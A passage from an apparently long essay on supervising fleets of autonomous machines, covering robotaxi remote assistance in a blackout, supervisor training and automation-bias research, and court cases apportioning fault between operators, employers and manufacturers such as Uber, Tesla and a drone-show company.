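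As a hypothetical example, suppose 600 cars are in the affected area. On a normal day, each makes one 30-second request an hour, which keeps five assistants busy. In the blackout, each car reaches a dark traffic light after every two minutes of driving and requests a 30-second check each time, which would keep 120 assistants busy. If only 70 were available, each car would wait nearly two minutes at every junction, even if no other city needed help.

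Sharing a queue doesn't solve this problem, because everyone in the pool is busy at once. The stopped cars also make it worse. The American legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted at Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if assistants handle each car separately.

Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It could also let one person confirm a blackout for a whole district, just as the OFFSET commanders gave one order to many drones. That would clear the backlog quickly, but a mistaken answer would reach every car in the district.

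Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since Waymo decided how many people to have on duty and when to stop the service. But the rule that made cars request confirmation was a design choice. Waymo says it adopted the rule early on out of caution and hadn't yet adjusted it to a fleet of this size.

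### Caps, response times and demonstrations

A fixed cap on the number of machines per person, such as the FAA's current limit of one drone per remote pilot, is the easiest rule to enforce because an inspector only has to count. But a cap doesn't account for how much help the machines need. A limit of 40 cars per assistant would let one person supervise 40 cars that each stop every ten minutes, but not 50 cars that each stop once a day. A cap also gives companies no reward for building machines that need less help.

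A limit on workload or response time fits the work better. California already requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and a regulator could set a similar limit for requests from the vehicles. The limit shouldn't be based on averages, because a company that answered within seconds all month but failed for one evening would still have an excellent average. A limit on the slowest 1% of requests in any hour would detect that failure. Managers might press assistants to answer faster, leading them to approve requests without looking, so regulators would also have to check a sample of the answers. Response times don't cover machines that are in trouble but haven't requested help.

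The third kind of rule requires the company to show that its staff can cope, both in the busiest normal hour and when one fault affects the whole fleet. Only this rule directly tests for that second problem. After the blackout, Koopman said in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. Much of the test would have to take place in a simulator, probably the company's own, because nobody can stage an earthquake. A company could also put its best people on shift that day, much as OFFSET relied on commanders who had built the system. The regulator should pick the shift without notice, and repeat the test when the fleet grows or the software changes significantly.

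These rules work best together. A new company could start under a low cap, earn a higher one through a demonstration, and keep it only while its response times stay within the limit. If the response-time records showed after an accident that several robots were usually waiting at 3 a.m., the warehouse supervisor could argue that nobody in her position could have checked every alarm, and the company could hardly claim that it didn't know about the backlog.

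## What training makes a competent supervisor?

A supervisor with ten robots instead of 20 has time to check each alarm, but she still has to understand what she sees and know how to respond. People who write training rules disagree about what that takes. Some say she must be able to do the machine's job by hand, in case she has to. This is one argument for requiring a driving licence in the dispute over Waymo's overseas assistants. Germany requires technical supervisors to have a degree, on the assumption that they need to understand the engineering. Many psychologists would spend most of the training time teaching supervisors to judge when to distrust the machine.

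Training also affects who is at fault when someone is hurt. A warehouse robot might stop eleven times for shrink-wrap and a twelfth time for a person. If the supervisor assumes the twelfth stop is also for shrink-wrap and restarts the robot, it could break the person's leg. If nobody taught her that this could happen, whoever planned her training shares the blame.

### Pilots and enlisted operators

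The best-known evidence on manual skills comes from American military drones. The Air Force first gave its Predators to officers who had already learned to fly crewed aircraft, while the Army trained enlisted soldiers who didn't need to be pilots. Supporters of each policy have claimed that theirs produced the better safety record.

In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing acquisition chief, said that the Air Force's insistence on pilots was causing needless crashes. The Register (2009) warned that news outlets reported his figures differently and that his staff had issued corrections. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) reports Pentagon figures showing that the Air Force had acquired 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in serious accidents. Investigators attributed 36% of those losses to human error, and 15% of the accidents happened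 during landing.

A year later, in *Enlisted or Officer Drone Pilots?*, Air Force major Rafnson (2010) argued the opposite. He calculated that Army drones crashed 3.6 times as often. His figures, read off a Pentagon chart, show the rate of serious accidents when each model had flown 10,000 hours.

| Drone | Service | Weight | Serious accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Army | 170 kg | 375 |
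| Hunter | Army | 885 kg | 95 |
| I-Gnat-ER | Army | 1,361 kg | 26 |
| Predator | Air Force | 1,021 kg | 45 |
| Reaper | Air Force | 4,763 kg | 47 |
| Global Hawk | Air Force | 14,629 kg | 46 |

Rafnson added up the three rates for each service and compared the totals, 496 and 138. Adding the rates makes no sense, because a service would look worse merely for buying a fourth model. Most of the Army's total comes from the small Shadow. The I-Gnat-ER, the Army drone closest in size to the Predator, crashed less often than the Predator, though the Army had only 25 of them.

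Automatic landing also complicates the comparison. The Army's Shadow and its version of the Predator, the Sky Warrior, landed themselves. A ground radar tracked the aircraft, and software kept it on course and made it circle for another attempt if a gust pushed it off. Air Force pilots landed Predators by hand while looking at a narrow camera picture. A general at Kandahar told Route Fifty that a Predator low on fuel in a crosswind handled almost like a paper aeroplane. But even if automatic landing had prevented every landing accident, it would have saved only about ten of the 65 lost Predators. The Shadow had the worst rate in the table even though it landed automatically.

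Drones also become safer as their makers and crews gain experience. *Real Time Cockpit Resource Management (CRM) Training* (Kaiser, Eberhart and colleagues, 2010) cites studies that put the Predator's accident rate at 32 per 100,000 hours up to 2003, and the rate of its most serious accidents below 10 by 2006. The Air Force used trained pilots throughout, so something else must have brought the rate down. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) warns against comparing an aircraft that has flown about 140,000 hours with one that has flown more than four million.

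The causes of the accidents do not settle the argument either. *A Review of US Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accidents* (2020) examined 288 accidents from 2010 to 2015 and found that about 76% were not due to human error. That leaves roughly a quarter that were, compared with 36% for the Air Force's Predator. But the two figures are hard to compare because they cover different years, and the Army counted reported accidents in general while the Air Force counted only lost aircraft.

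A fairer test would compare both kinds of crew on the same drone, and the Air Force came close to running one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs* reports that a severe shortage of drone pilots led the Air Force chief of staff to order two changes in September 2008. Each year 100 new graduates of pilot training would go to drones instead of crewed aircraft, and a trial would test whether people with no pilot training could learn the job. Shephard Media's *First group of UPT pilots graduate from Predator training* reports that the first of these graduates took a Predator course with 84 hours of classes, 16 in a simulator and eight of flying. An instructor praised their "ability and willingness to learn", but that doesn't show how they compared with experienced pilots.

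Kaiser and colleagues were collecting instructors' grades when the first class of non-pilots came through. They excluded that class from their analysis because its students were far less experienced than the others. This was reasonable because their study had a different question, but it removed the comparison that would have been most useful here.

The Air Force kept its drone-only pilots, and in 2016 it began training enlisted airmen to fly the unarmed Global Hawk. Its experience shows that large drone fleets can operate without pilots from crewed aircraft, but not which crews are safer.

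### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots are a better guide to how skills fade, because they all learned to fly by hand and then left most of the work to the autopilot. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, removing the automation a piece at a time. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours.

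The 16 pilots had kept their manual flying skills well. With the autopilot and the steering guidance off, they strayed off course on only one of 48 legs while arriving at the airport. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than ten knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

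Without the computer that normally navigates, nearly all the pilots could still work the old radio equipment, but they lost track of what came next. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three went below the minimum permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument faults, then gave the pilots faulty instruments. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Pilots who had practised puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar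 failures. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Kent Williams found that pilots handled emergencies well when the events happened just as they had in training, but much less reliably when they came as a surprise.

The 2014 study didn't test the pilots earlier in their careers, so it can't prove that they had lost these skills. Older work provides some evidence of such loss. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without practice. They retained their hand-eye skills well, but their memory for procedures declined considerably.

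In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found a growth dropped from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed to the drop. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* raises the possibility that people don't notice the loss. If they don't, testing a supervisor's skills is more reliable than asking whether she still feels confident.

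A remote driver needs to be able to drive. But for someone who can only stop, restart or redirect a machine, these findings suggest less training in manual control and more in working out where the machine is, what it will do next and which of its readings are false.

### Practising with a machine that fails

People check a machine's work more thoroughly when they have seen it fail in training than when they have only been told that it can. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated life-support system with a program that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Everyone was told during training that the program could fail, but only some of them saw it make wrong diagnoses. That group later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. People who accepted a false diagnosis in the test tended to have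 checked least.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a companion experiment that used silent failures. During training, the program missed two of ten faults for about half of the 23 engineering students whose results counted, and caught all ten for the rest. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the program missed two faults and misdiagnosed a third.

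| | Experienced missed faults in training | Only heard that failures could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

By the second missed fault, the groups were almost equal. The students who had only heard about failures had now experienced one, which seems to have taught them as much as two failures in training had taught the others. Since people learn from their first failure, it should happen in a simulator.

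When the program gave the false diagnosis, however, 74% of the students followed it, with hardly any difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Practice with missed faults made people watch more closely when the program reported nothing, but it didn't make them doubt its diagnoses. A course therefore has to include each kind of failure that matters.

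Some psychologists are more pessimistic. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. If "prevent" means eliminate, the Berlin results are consistent with this, since some trained students still missed faults. But cutting the share who miss the first fault from 80% to 18% would be well worth the cost of a simulator session. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also found that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation does.

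The Berlin experiments were small and tested people shortly after training, so they don't show whether the effect would last through six months of quiet night shifts. The warehouse supervisor also had a different problem, because she had learned from eleven false alarms that alarms meant nothing. Her training should probably have included a real alarm after a long series of false ones, but that is a guess from these results, and the experiments didn't test it.

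### What aviation added to flying skill

In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain worked on a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer mentioned the fuel, but neither he nor the first officer pressed the captain hard enough. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. All three men knew how to fly, but they lacked a way to get an urgent fact to the person making the decision.

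Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains crews to divide tasks, tell each other what they know and challenge decisions that look wrong. The FAA developed a course for its own crews after three accidents involving its flight-inspection aircraft (Flight Safety Foundation, 1997). In a 1994 study of 37 major American airline accidents, the NTSB found that crew members in 31 of them had failed to monitor or challenge one another's errors.

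There is good evidence that crew resource management training changes how people behave on a course, but much less evidence that it prevents accidents. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues) pooled 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 evaluations and concluded that the training's true impact was still unknown. In acute medicine, *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) also calls for stronger studies. Serious airline accidents are now so rare that an effect on them would be hard to detect even if the training worked very well.

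The trial closest to robot supervision is by Kaiser and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells such courses. Earlier research had traced most Predator drone accidents partly to human factors, commonly including poor coordination, fixation on one task, misplaced priorities or a wrong response. Over 18 months and 27 classes with 540 aircrew, Kaiser's team introduced improved lessons, interactive accident histories, a multitasking game and a team game.

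In the team game, four students ran an imaginary spaceship. On their first mission, some became so absorbed in charging its batteries that they neglected to navigate. On the second they shared the work much better, though part of the improvement may have come from practice at the game. Instructors then graded students in a real Predator and in a simulated emergency, with inconclusive results. Classes that had received all four kinds of training scored higher than the control classes in two of four comparisons and lower in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Instructors recorded fewer mistakes in the trained classes in 12 of 16 comparisons, which is more encouraging, but the comparisons weren't independent because they involved the same students.

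Aviation also retests people after they qualify. American airline captains must pass a proficiency check every year, with either another check or simulator training in between. Casner and colleagues' results support frequent practice of procedures, but also suggest a check becomes less useful once everyone knows which failures it will contain.

A trained supervisor must also be fit for duty. American airline pilots must declare before a flight that they are fit, and the airline may not keep anyone on duty who reports being too tired. In 2000, Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer found that after 17 to 19 hours awake, people did about as badly on some tests as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, or even worse. A well-trained supervisor at the end of a double shift may therefore be less competent than a rested beginner.

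Much of this assumes a crew. The warehouse supervisor was alone at 3:10 a.m. and had nobody to challenge her or take over dealing with the jam. Teaching her to speak up would help only if the company also gave her someone to call.

### Six competences and how to examine them

The list below is based on this evidence and the accidents described earlier. It leaves out manual control, which only some supervisors need, and general engineering, which matters mainly to people who diagnose or repair the machine.

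| Competence | What an examiner could do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the operating limits | Describe the weather, load and route, and ask whether the machine may go | Judgement |
| Knowing how the machine fails | Run a simulated shift in which it misses one fault and misdiagnoses another | Two small experiments |
| Recognising overload | Add alarms until she has to drop something, and note what she drops and when she calls for help | Accident research; mixed training results |
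| Stopping and restarting | Stage a stop in which the first camera view doesn't show the person in the way | Accident reports |
| Handing over | Have her take over halfway through a shift from a colleague who leaves out one important fact | A hospital study and an accident report |
| Refusing an order | Have an assessor play a manager who wants the machine restarted too soon | Judgement |

A candidate should have to apply operating limits as well as remember them. At Kandahar, for example, a crosswind that a Predator could handle with full tanks might be too strong for it at the end of the mission, when it was lighter.

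An examiner testing how candidates handle overload can look for particular habits. The most common faults in the Predator trial were getting distracted by the radio and taking too long to choose a course of action. A candidate who calls for help with three alarms waiting should score better than one who clears all three by guessing.

A drone crash near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 shows why handover and restarting need a practical test. The screen froze at one of two control desks for a Predator B on border patrol, so the pilot switched control to the other desk. Each desk had a lever that could control either the engine or the camera. The second desk's lever had been adjusting the camera, and its position cut off the fuel when that desk took over the engine. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before switching, but he didn't follow it, and the engine stopped. He had thousands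 of hours in crewed aircraft but only 27 on this model. The designers also deserve some blame for giving one lever two very different jobs.

The best evidence on handovers comes from nine North American children's hospitals, where Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced a standard way for doctors to pass on patients at the end of a shift. They reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23% across 10,740 admissions. The study had no separate control group, and hospital wards differ from robot fleets, but the method transfers easily. The person leaving says what is wrong, what might go wrong next and what to do about it, and the person arriving repeats it back.

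Refusing an order is the hardest skill to test, because every candidate knows that the manager in the test is only acting. Passing shows only that a candidate knows the rule and can word a refusal. An inspector would learn more from the company's records of real refusals, and from checking whether the people who refused were still getting shifts a few months later.

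## How much fault courts have required, and of whom

No court seems to have decided how carefully a person must supervise a fleet of robots. But courts have dealt with people who let a machine fly or drive and then missed something. They have nearly always found the person at the controls at fault, though they have differed on who else was to blame and who had to pay.

### A constant lookout on autopilot

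An early American case is *Brouse v. United States* (Freed, 1949). In July 1947, an Army fighter on autopilot, or "under robot control", was crossing Ohio at 220 mph when it hit a small Aeronca Cub, killing its pilot and passenger. The Army pilot said he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds, but he never saw the Cub and didn't know he had hit it until he was back at base.

Judge Freed held that the duty "to keep a proper and constant lookout is unavoidable" for those in charge of a plane under robot control, particularly on an established airway. The autopilot did not lower the standard of care. At 220 mph the fighter covered nearly 1.5 km in the 15 seconds between looks, but Freed didn't say whether he thought that was too long or disbelieved the pilot. He also didn't consider whether anyone can keep up a constant lookout, a question on which Mackworth had published results only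 a year earlier.

The pilot breached the duty, but the government paid the damages, about $19,900 in total. The families had sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the United States liable for its employees' negligence.

In two later disasters, juries again blamed crews for how they had used automatic navigation. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines jet that had strayed far off course into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. An international agreement capped damages at $75,000 a passenger unless the airline was guilty of wilful misconduct, which is close to recklessness. In 1989 a jury in Washington found that the crew had committed wilful misconduct. An appeals court upheld that finding in 1991 but struck out $50 million in punitive damages.

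In the other case, a jury divided the fault. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, entered the letter R into the flight computer to select a nearby radio beacon. The computer's first option for R was a beacon near Bogotá, and the autopilot turned the aircraft towards it. The crew noticed too late, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159 people. In 2000 the federal jury assigned 75% of the fault to the airline, 17% to the company that supplied the navigation data and 8% to the computer's manufacturer. The crew should have checked where the aircraft was going, but the jury evidently thought the suppliers had made the mistake easier to make.

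### The safety driver in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's test car, was looking down shortly before it killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. According to Newsday (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could treat the conviction as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

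In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death through criminal negligence, a gross failure to notice a serious risk. Endangerment requires recklessness but not a death. By pleading guilty to endangerment, Vasquez admitted to a worse state of mind than negligent homicide requires, but not to causing the death. Plea bargains often produce such oddities, and hers is weak evidence of what a jury would have decided.

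The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. The authorities said she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was reading work messages on another phone on her knee. If her lawyers were right, Uber's messaging contributed to her distraction.

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road, though Uber had also told her to record events on a tablet. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had removed the second employee from the car, and asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The county attorney said the actual sentence reflected both mitigating and aggravating factors, so the staffing argument may have helped her, but it didn't clear her.

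Prosecutors never charged Uber. The local county attorney's office had worked with the company on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so it passed the decision to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. Arizona law may explain the decision, since a company there usually commits a felony only if a director or senior manager took part in the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. Polk also wrote the letter eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber.

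The same letter recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night". Investigators therefore continued to examine Vasquez's attention but not the company's decisions.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement avoided a precedent on Uber's liability. No court tested whether it was lawful for Uber to put only one person in the car, switch off the Volvo's emergency braking and rarely check the recordings.

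### A red light in Gardena

The California case involved an ordinary motorist. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad, who worked for a limousine service, was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires an attentive driver. Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation* reports that the car ran a red light in Gardena at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. The charges were believed to be the first felony charges in the United States against a driver using such a system.

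Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but in June 2023 he too received probation. A judge later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution, according to Fortune (2023). In the same week, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to fix the system that is supposed to keep drivers attentive.

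The recall doesn't excuse Riad for driving through a red light at 74 mph. But it supports the view of one victim's spouse, who blamed both Riad and Tesla in Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). The spouse also thought probation was too lenient.

Neither Riad nor Vasquez went to trial, so no appeals court reviewed how much inattention amounts to a crime when a machine is driving. Both cases also involved a death and a defendant supervising one vehicle from inside it, so they are an uncertain guide for someone watching 20 machines from a control room.

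### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The fullest American examination of how a driver and a designer share fault arose from a crash on 25 April 2019, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 mph. When he reached down for a phone he had dropped, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

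The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but sounded no alarm and didn't brake. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds away at that speed. He also knew it was his job, not the car's, to stop at signs, although he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

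Judge Beth Bloom let the families take two main theories of defective design to trial, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*:

- Drivers could turn on Autopilot on roads it couldn't handle. The manual said Autosteer, its steering function, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this two-lane road.
- The car did too little to keep drivers attentive. A driver who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the trip that ended in the crash.

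The second theory seems stronger. Tesla had a record of McGee's habits and still let him undo each penalty in seconds. An expert for the families testified that a longer wait would have prevented the crash.

Tesla's best argument was about causation. The families' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that disabling Autopilot wouldn't have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But the jury only had to find that a defect was one legal cause of the harm. It found this in August 2025 and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

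The jury valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides's estate and $70 million for Angulo. Florida makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed a third of the $129 million total, or $42.6 million. McGee had already settled for an undisclosed sum. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the full amount, despite the driver's mistake.

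The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls this award perhaps even more significant than the finding of a defect. In Florida, punitive damages require intentional misconduct or gross negligence. A party can therefore bear the smaller share of responsibility for an accident and still have acted badly enough to owe punitive damages.

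Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. It argues that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The families had said the car should have had mapped limits on where Autopilot worked, a camera watching the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups reply that none of these was industry custom in 2019 and that the braking would have caused dangerous false stops. They warn that such verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features at all.

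The point about false braking is reasonable, since Uber gave the same reason for delaying its car's brakes. The point about custom is weaker, because Cadillac had sold a car with both mapped limits and a driver-facing camera since 2017, and making a driver wait longer after a strikeout requires no new technology. The brief also calls the punitive award almost five times the compensation. That is correct for Tesla's share, but the award is only about one and a half times the full $129 million.

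In September the families answered that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla again asked the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December. If it reverses on the ground that McGee overrode the system, the main American precedent for sharing fault between a distracted driver and a manufacturer will be gone.

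### The nearest case to a robot fleet

The closest case to the warehouse from 2026 is a December 2024 drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, where a drone hit seven-year-old Alexander Edgerton at about 45 mph. He needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarises the NTSB's final report, published in September. The flight area was 59 feet out of position, which brought the show closer to the crowd, and the pilot hadn't updated the virtual boundary meant to contain the drones. The pilot then lost control of 43 drones but continued the show.

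The pilot told investigators that intervening could have created more hazards. This may be true, because stopping a swarm in mid-air can bring many drones down at once. The clearer fault came before take-off, and the pilot admitted that another five or ten minutes with the checklist might have changed the outcome.

Sky Elements, the company that ran the show, agreed that its procedures "were not followed that night". It now requires two certified pilots, independent checks of the settings, and a signed checklist. These changes suggest the precautions were affordable, although American courts generally don't let a claimant use later improvements to prove negligence. Alexander's mother sued the company and the city. The parties have reached a confidential settlement, which a judge still has to approve, so this case probably won't set a precedent either.

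Criminal courts do convict people who fly drones by hand. In June 2026 a New Zealand court convicted a man of careless flying and other offences near Napier Airport, where he had flown his drone thousands of feet above the legal limit and, on one occasion, while an aircraft was landing. LiveNews.co.nz's *Drone operator sentenced for serious aviation safety breaches* (2026) reports a sentence of 150 hours of community work. New Zealand law punishes careless flying even if no one is hurt. It was also easy to identify the person responsible, because no software had chosen where the drone went.

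### What each grade of fault would catch

The table shows how the three main grades of fault would apply to these cases. The answers are judgements based on the reported facts, since no court applied all three grades to any one case.

| Conduct | Negligence | Gross negligence | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army pilot looks round every 15 seconds and misses the Cub | Yes | No | No |
| Drone-show pilot takes off without updating the boundary | Yes | Arguable | Only if the pilot knew it was wrong |
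| McGee reaches for his phone after 23 strikeouts | Yes | Probably | Arguable |
| Vasquez looks down for a third of the trip | Yes | Probably | Yes, by her plea |
| Uber rarely checks its drivers' recordings | Yes | Arguable | Only if managers knew how often drivers looked away |

Negligence covers every row, which makes it useful for compensation, but it also covers lapses that almost anyone would eventually make. If a prosecutor could convict on ordinary negligence, a supervisor could get a criminal record for an ordinary lapse of attention, which would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

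A recklessness standard avoids that problem because it requires the person to have known about the risk. But it is hard to apply to companies, where knowledge is often divided. In the warehouse, the supervisor knew about the eleven stops, a maintenance manager may have known about the sensor, and an engineer at the manufacturer knew what the button did. Perhaps none of them knew enough to be reckless. Requiring recklessness can also reward managers for not finding out about risks.

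Gross negligence is a better minimum for punishing an individual, because it excludes brief lapses but covers people who stop trying. It also works for companies, because a court can judge a staffing plan or recordings nobody reviewed without establishing what one manager was thinking. But the standard is vague. "Extreme departure" means little until courts have decided enough cases about supervisors, and almost all such cases so far have settled or ended in a plea.

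### Misidentification in the air force

Military courts have rarely punished people for attacking the wrong target by mistake. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Controllers on a nearby radar aircraft had tracked the helicopters earlier but didn't warn the pilots.

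The Air Force charged one of the pilots with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, and several officers on the radar aircraft with dereliction. It dropped every case except the one against Captain Jim Wang, who led the controllers, and a military jury acquitted him in June 1995. No one was convicted, but the Air Force later gave several officers critical evaluations and barred some of them from flying duties.

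American military law can punish simple negligence, so the rarity of convictions comes less from the law than from commanders, who decide whether to prosecute, and military juries, which may sympathise with people who had seconds to act. The generals wouldn't have been liable under command responsibility, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. The only person to stand trial was someone whose job was to watch a screen. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children, after the people watching him mistook him for a militant, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

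The victims' families are also less likely to be compensated than the families in *Brouse*. A rule the Supreme Court adopted in 1950 generally bars American service members' families from suing the government for deaths on duty, and the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from wartime combat.

### Who pays for the broken leg

In the United States, the man in the warehouse probably couldn't sue his employer or the supervisor for negligence. Workers' compensation would pay his medical bills and part of his lost wages without proof of fault, and in exchange most states bar such lawsuits. He could still sue the robot's manufacturer, so an American court might focus mostly on the button, even if the company's staffing was the bigger problem. A visiting delivery driver hit by the same robot could usually sue the company as well.

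In England, the injured man could sue all three. The table shows how their positions would probably change with the facts.

| What changes | Supervisor | Employer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably negligent | Liable for her fault, and probably its own | Liable if the button is a defect |
| The alarm has been false for months | Less likely to be negligent | Liable for keeping the alarm | Liable if a defect causes the false alarms |
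| The company has cut the second supervisor | Perhaps not negligent | Liable for the staffing | Little change |
| A manager ignored her warning | Depends on her power to stop the robot | Liable, and may face prosecution | Little change |
| She looks, but the robot has a hidden defect | Not negligent | Liable under a 1969 Act | Liable without fault |

On the original facts, the supervisor's position would be like the Army pilot's. She would be at fault, but her employer's insurer would almost certainly pay. The House of Lords held in 1957 that an employer could recover such a payment from the careless employee. Insurers then agreed among themselves not to pursue employees unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

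Eleven harmless stops are a weak excuse for not checking the twelfth. If one alarm in 10,000 involves a person, a supervisor would see eleven harmless ones in a row 99.9% of the time, so the run is almost no evidence about the twelfth. Repeated stops in one aisle are also a reason for somebody to go and see what is wrong. If the alarm had sounded falsely 40 times a night for six months, a judge would be more likely to accept that a reasonably careful person would no longer check every one. The employer would then have to explain why it had kept an alarm that its staff had learned to ignore.

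**Understaffing.** Suppose the company had cut the second night supervisor a month earlier and the jam was blocking a fire exit. Leaving the jam to check the camera might then have been the more dangerous choice. If she wasn't negligent, the company wouldn't be vicariously liable for her, but it would still be liable for its own failure to provide a safe system of work. Vasquez's case suggests that understaffing may reduce a criminal sentence without removing the guilt.

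**A warning to management.** Suppose she had phoned the maintenance manager at 1:30 a.m. about the sensor, and he had told her to keep the robot running. The company could no longer say it didn't know. In Britain, a company commits a crime if it breaches its duty to its workers under the 1974 Act, and if the breach was due to a senior manager's neglect, prosecutors can charge that manager too. The main federal workplace-safety crime in the United States requires a wilful violation that kills someone, so it wouldn't cover a broken leg.

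The phone call could also count against the supervisor, because it proves she knew the robot was unreliable. If she had the authority to take it out of service, a court would want to know why she released it again without looking. If she didn't, her warning was probably all anyone could expect of her, though she should still have checked the camera. The 1974 Act also makes it a crime for employees to fail to take reasonable care of others at work. In principle, a British prosecutor could therefore charge her for ordinary carelessness, though regulators usually pursue the employer.

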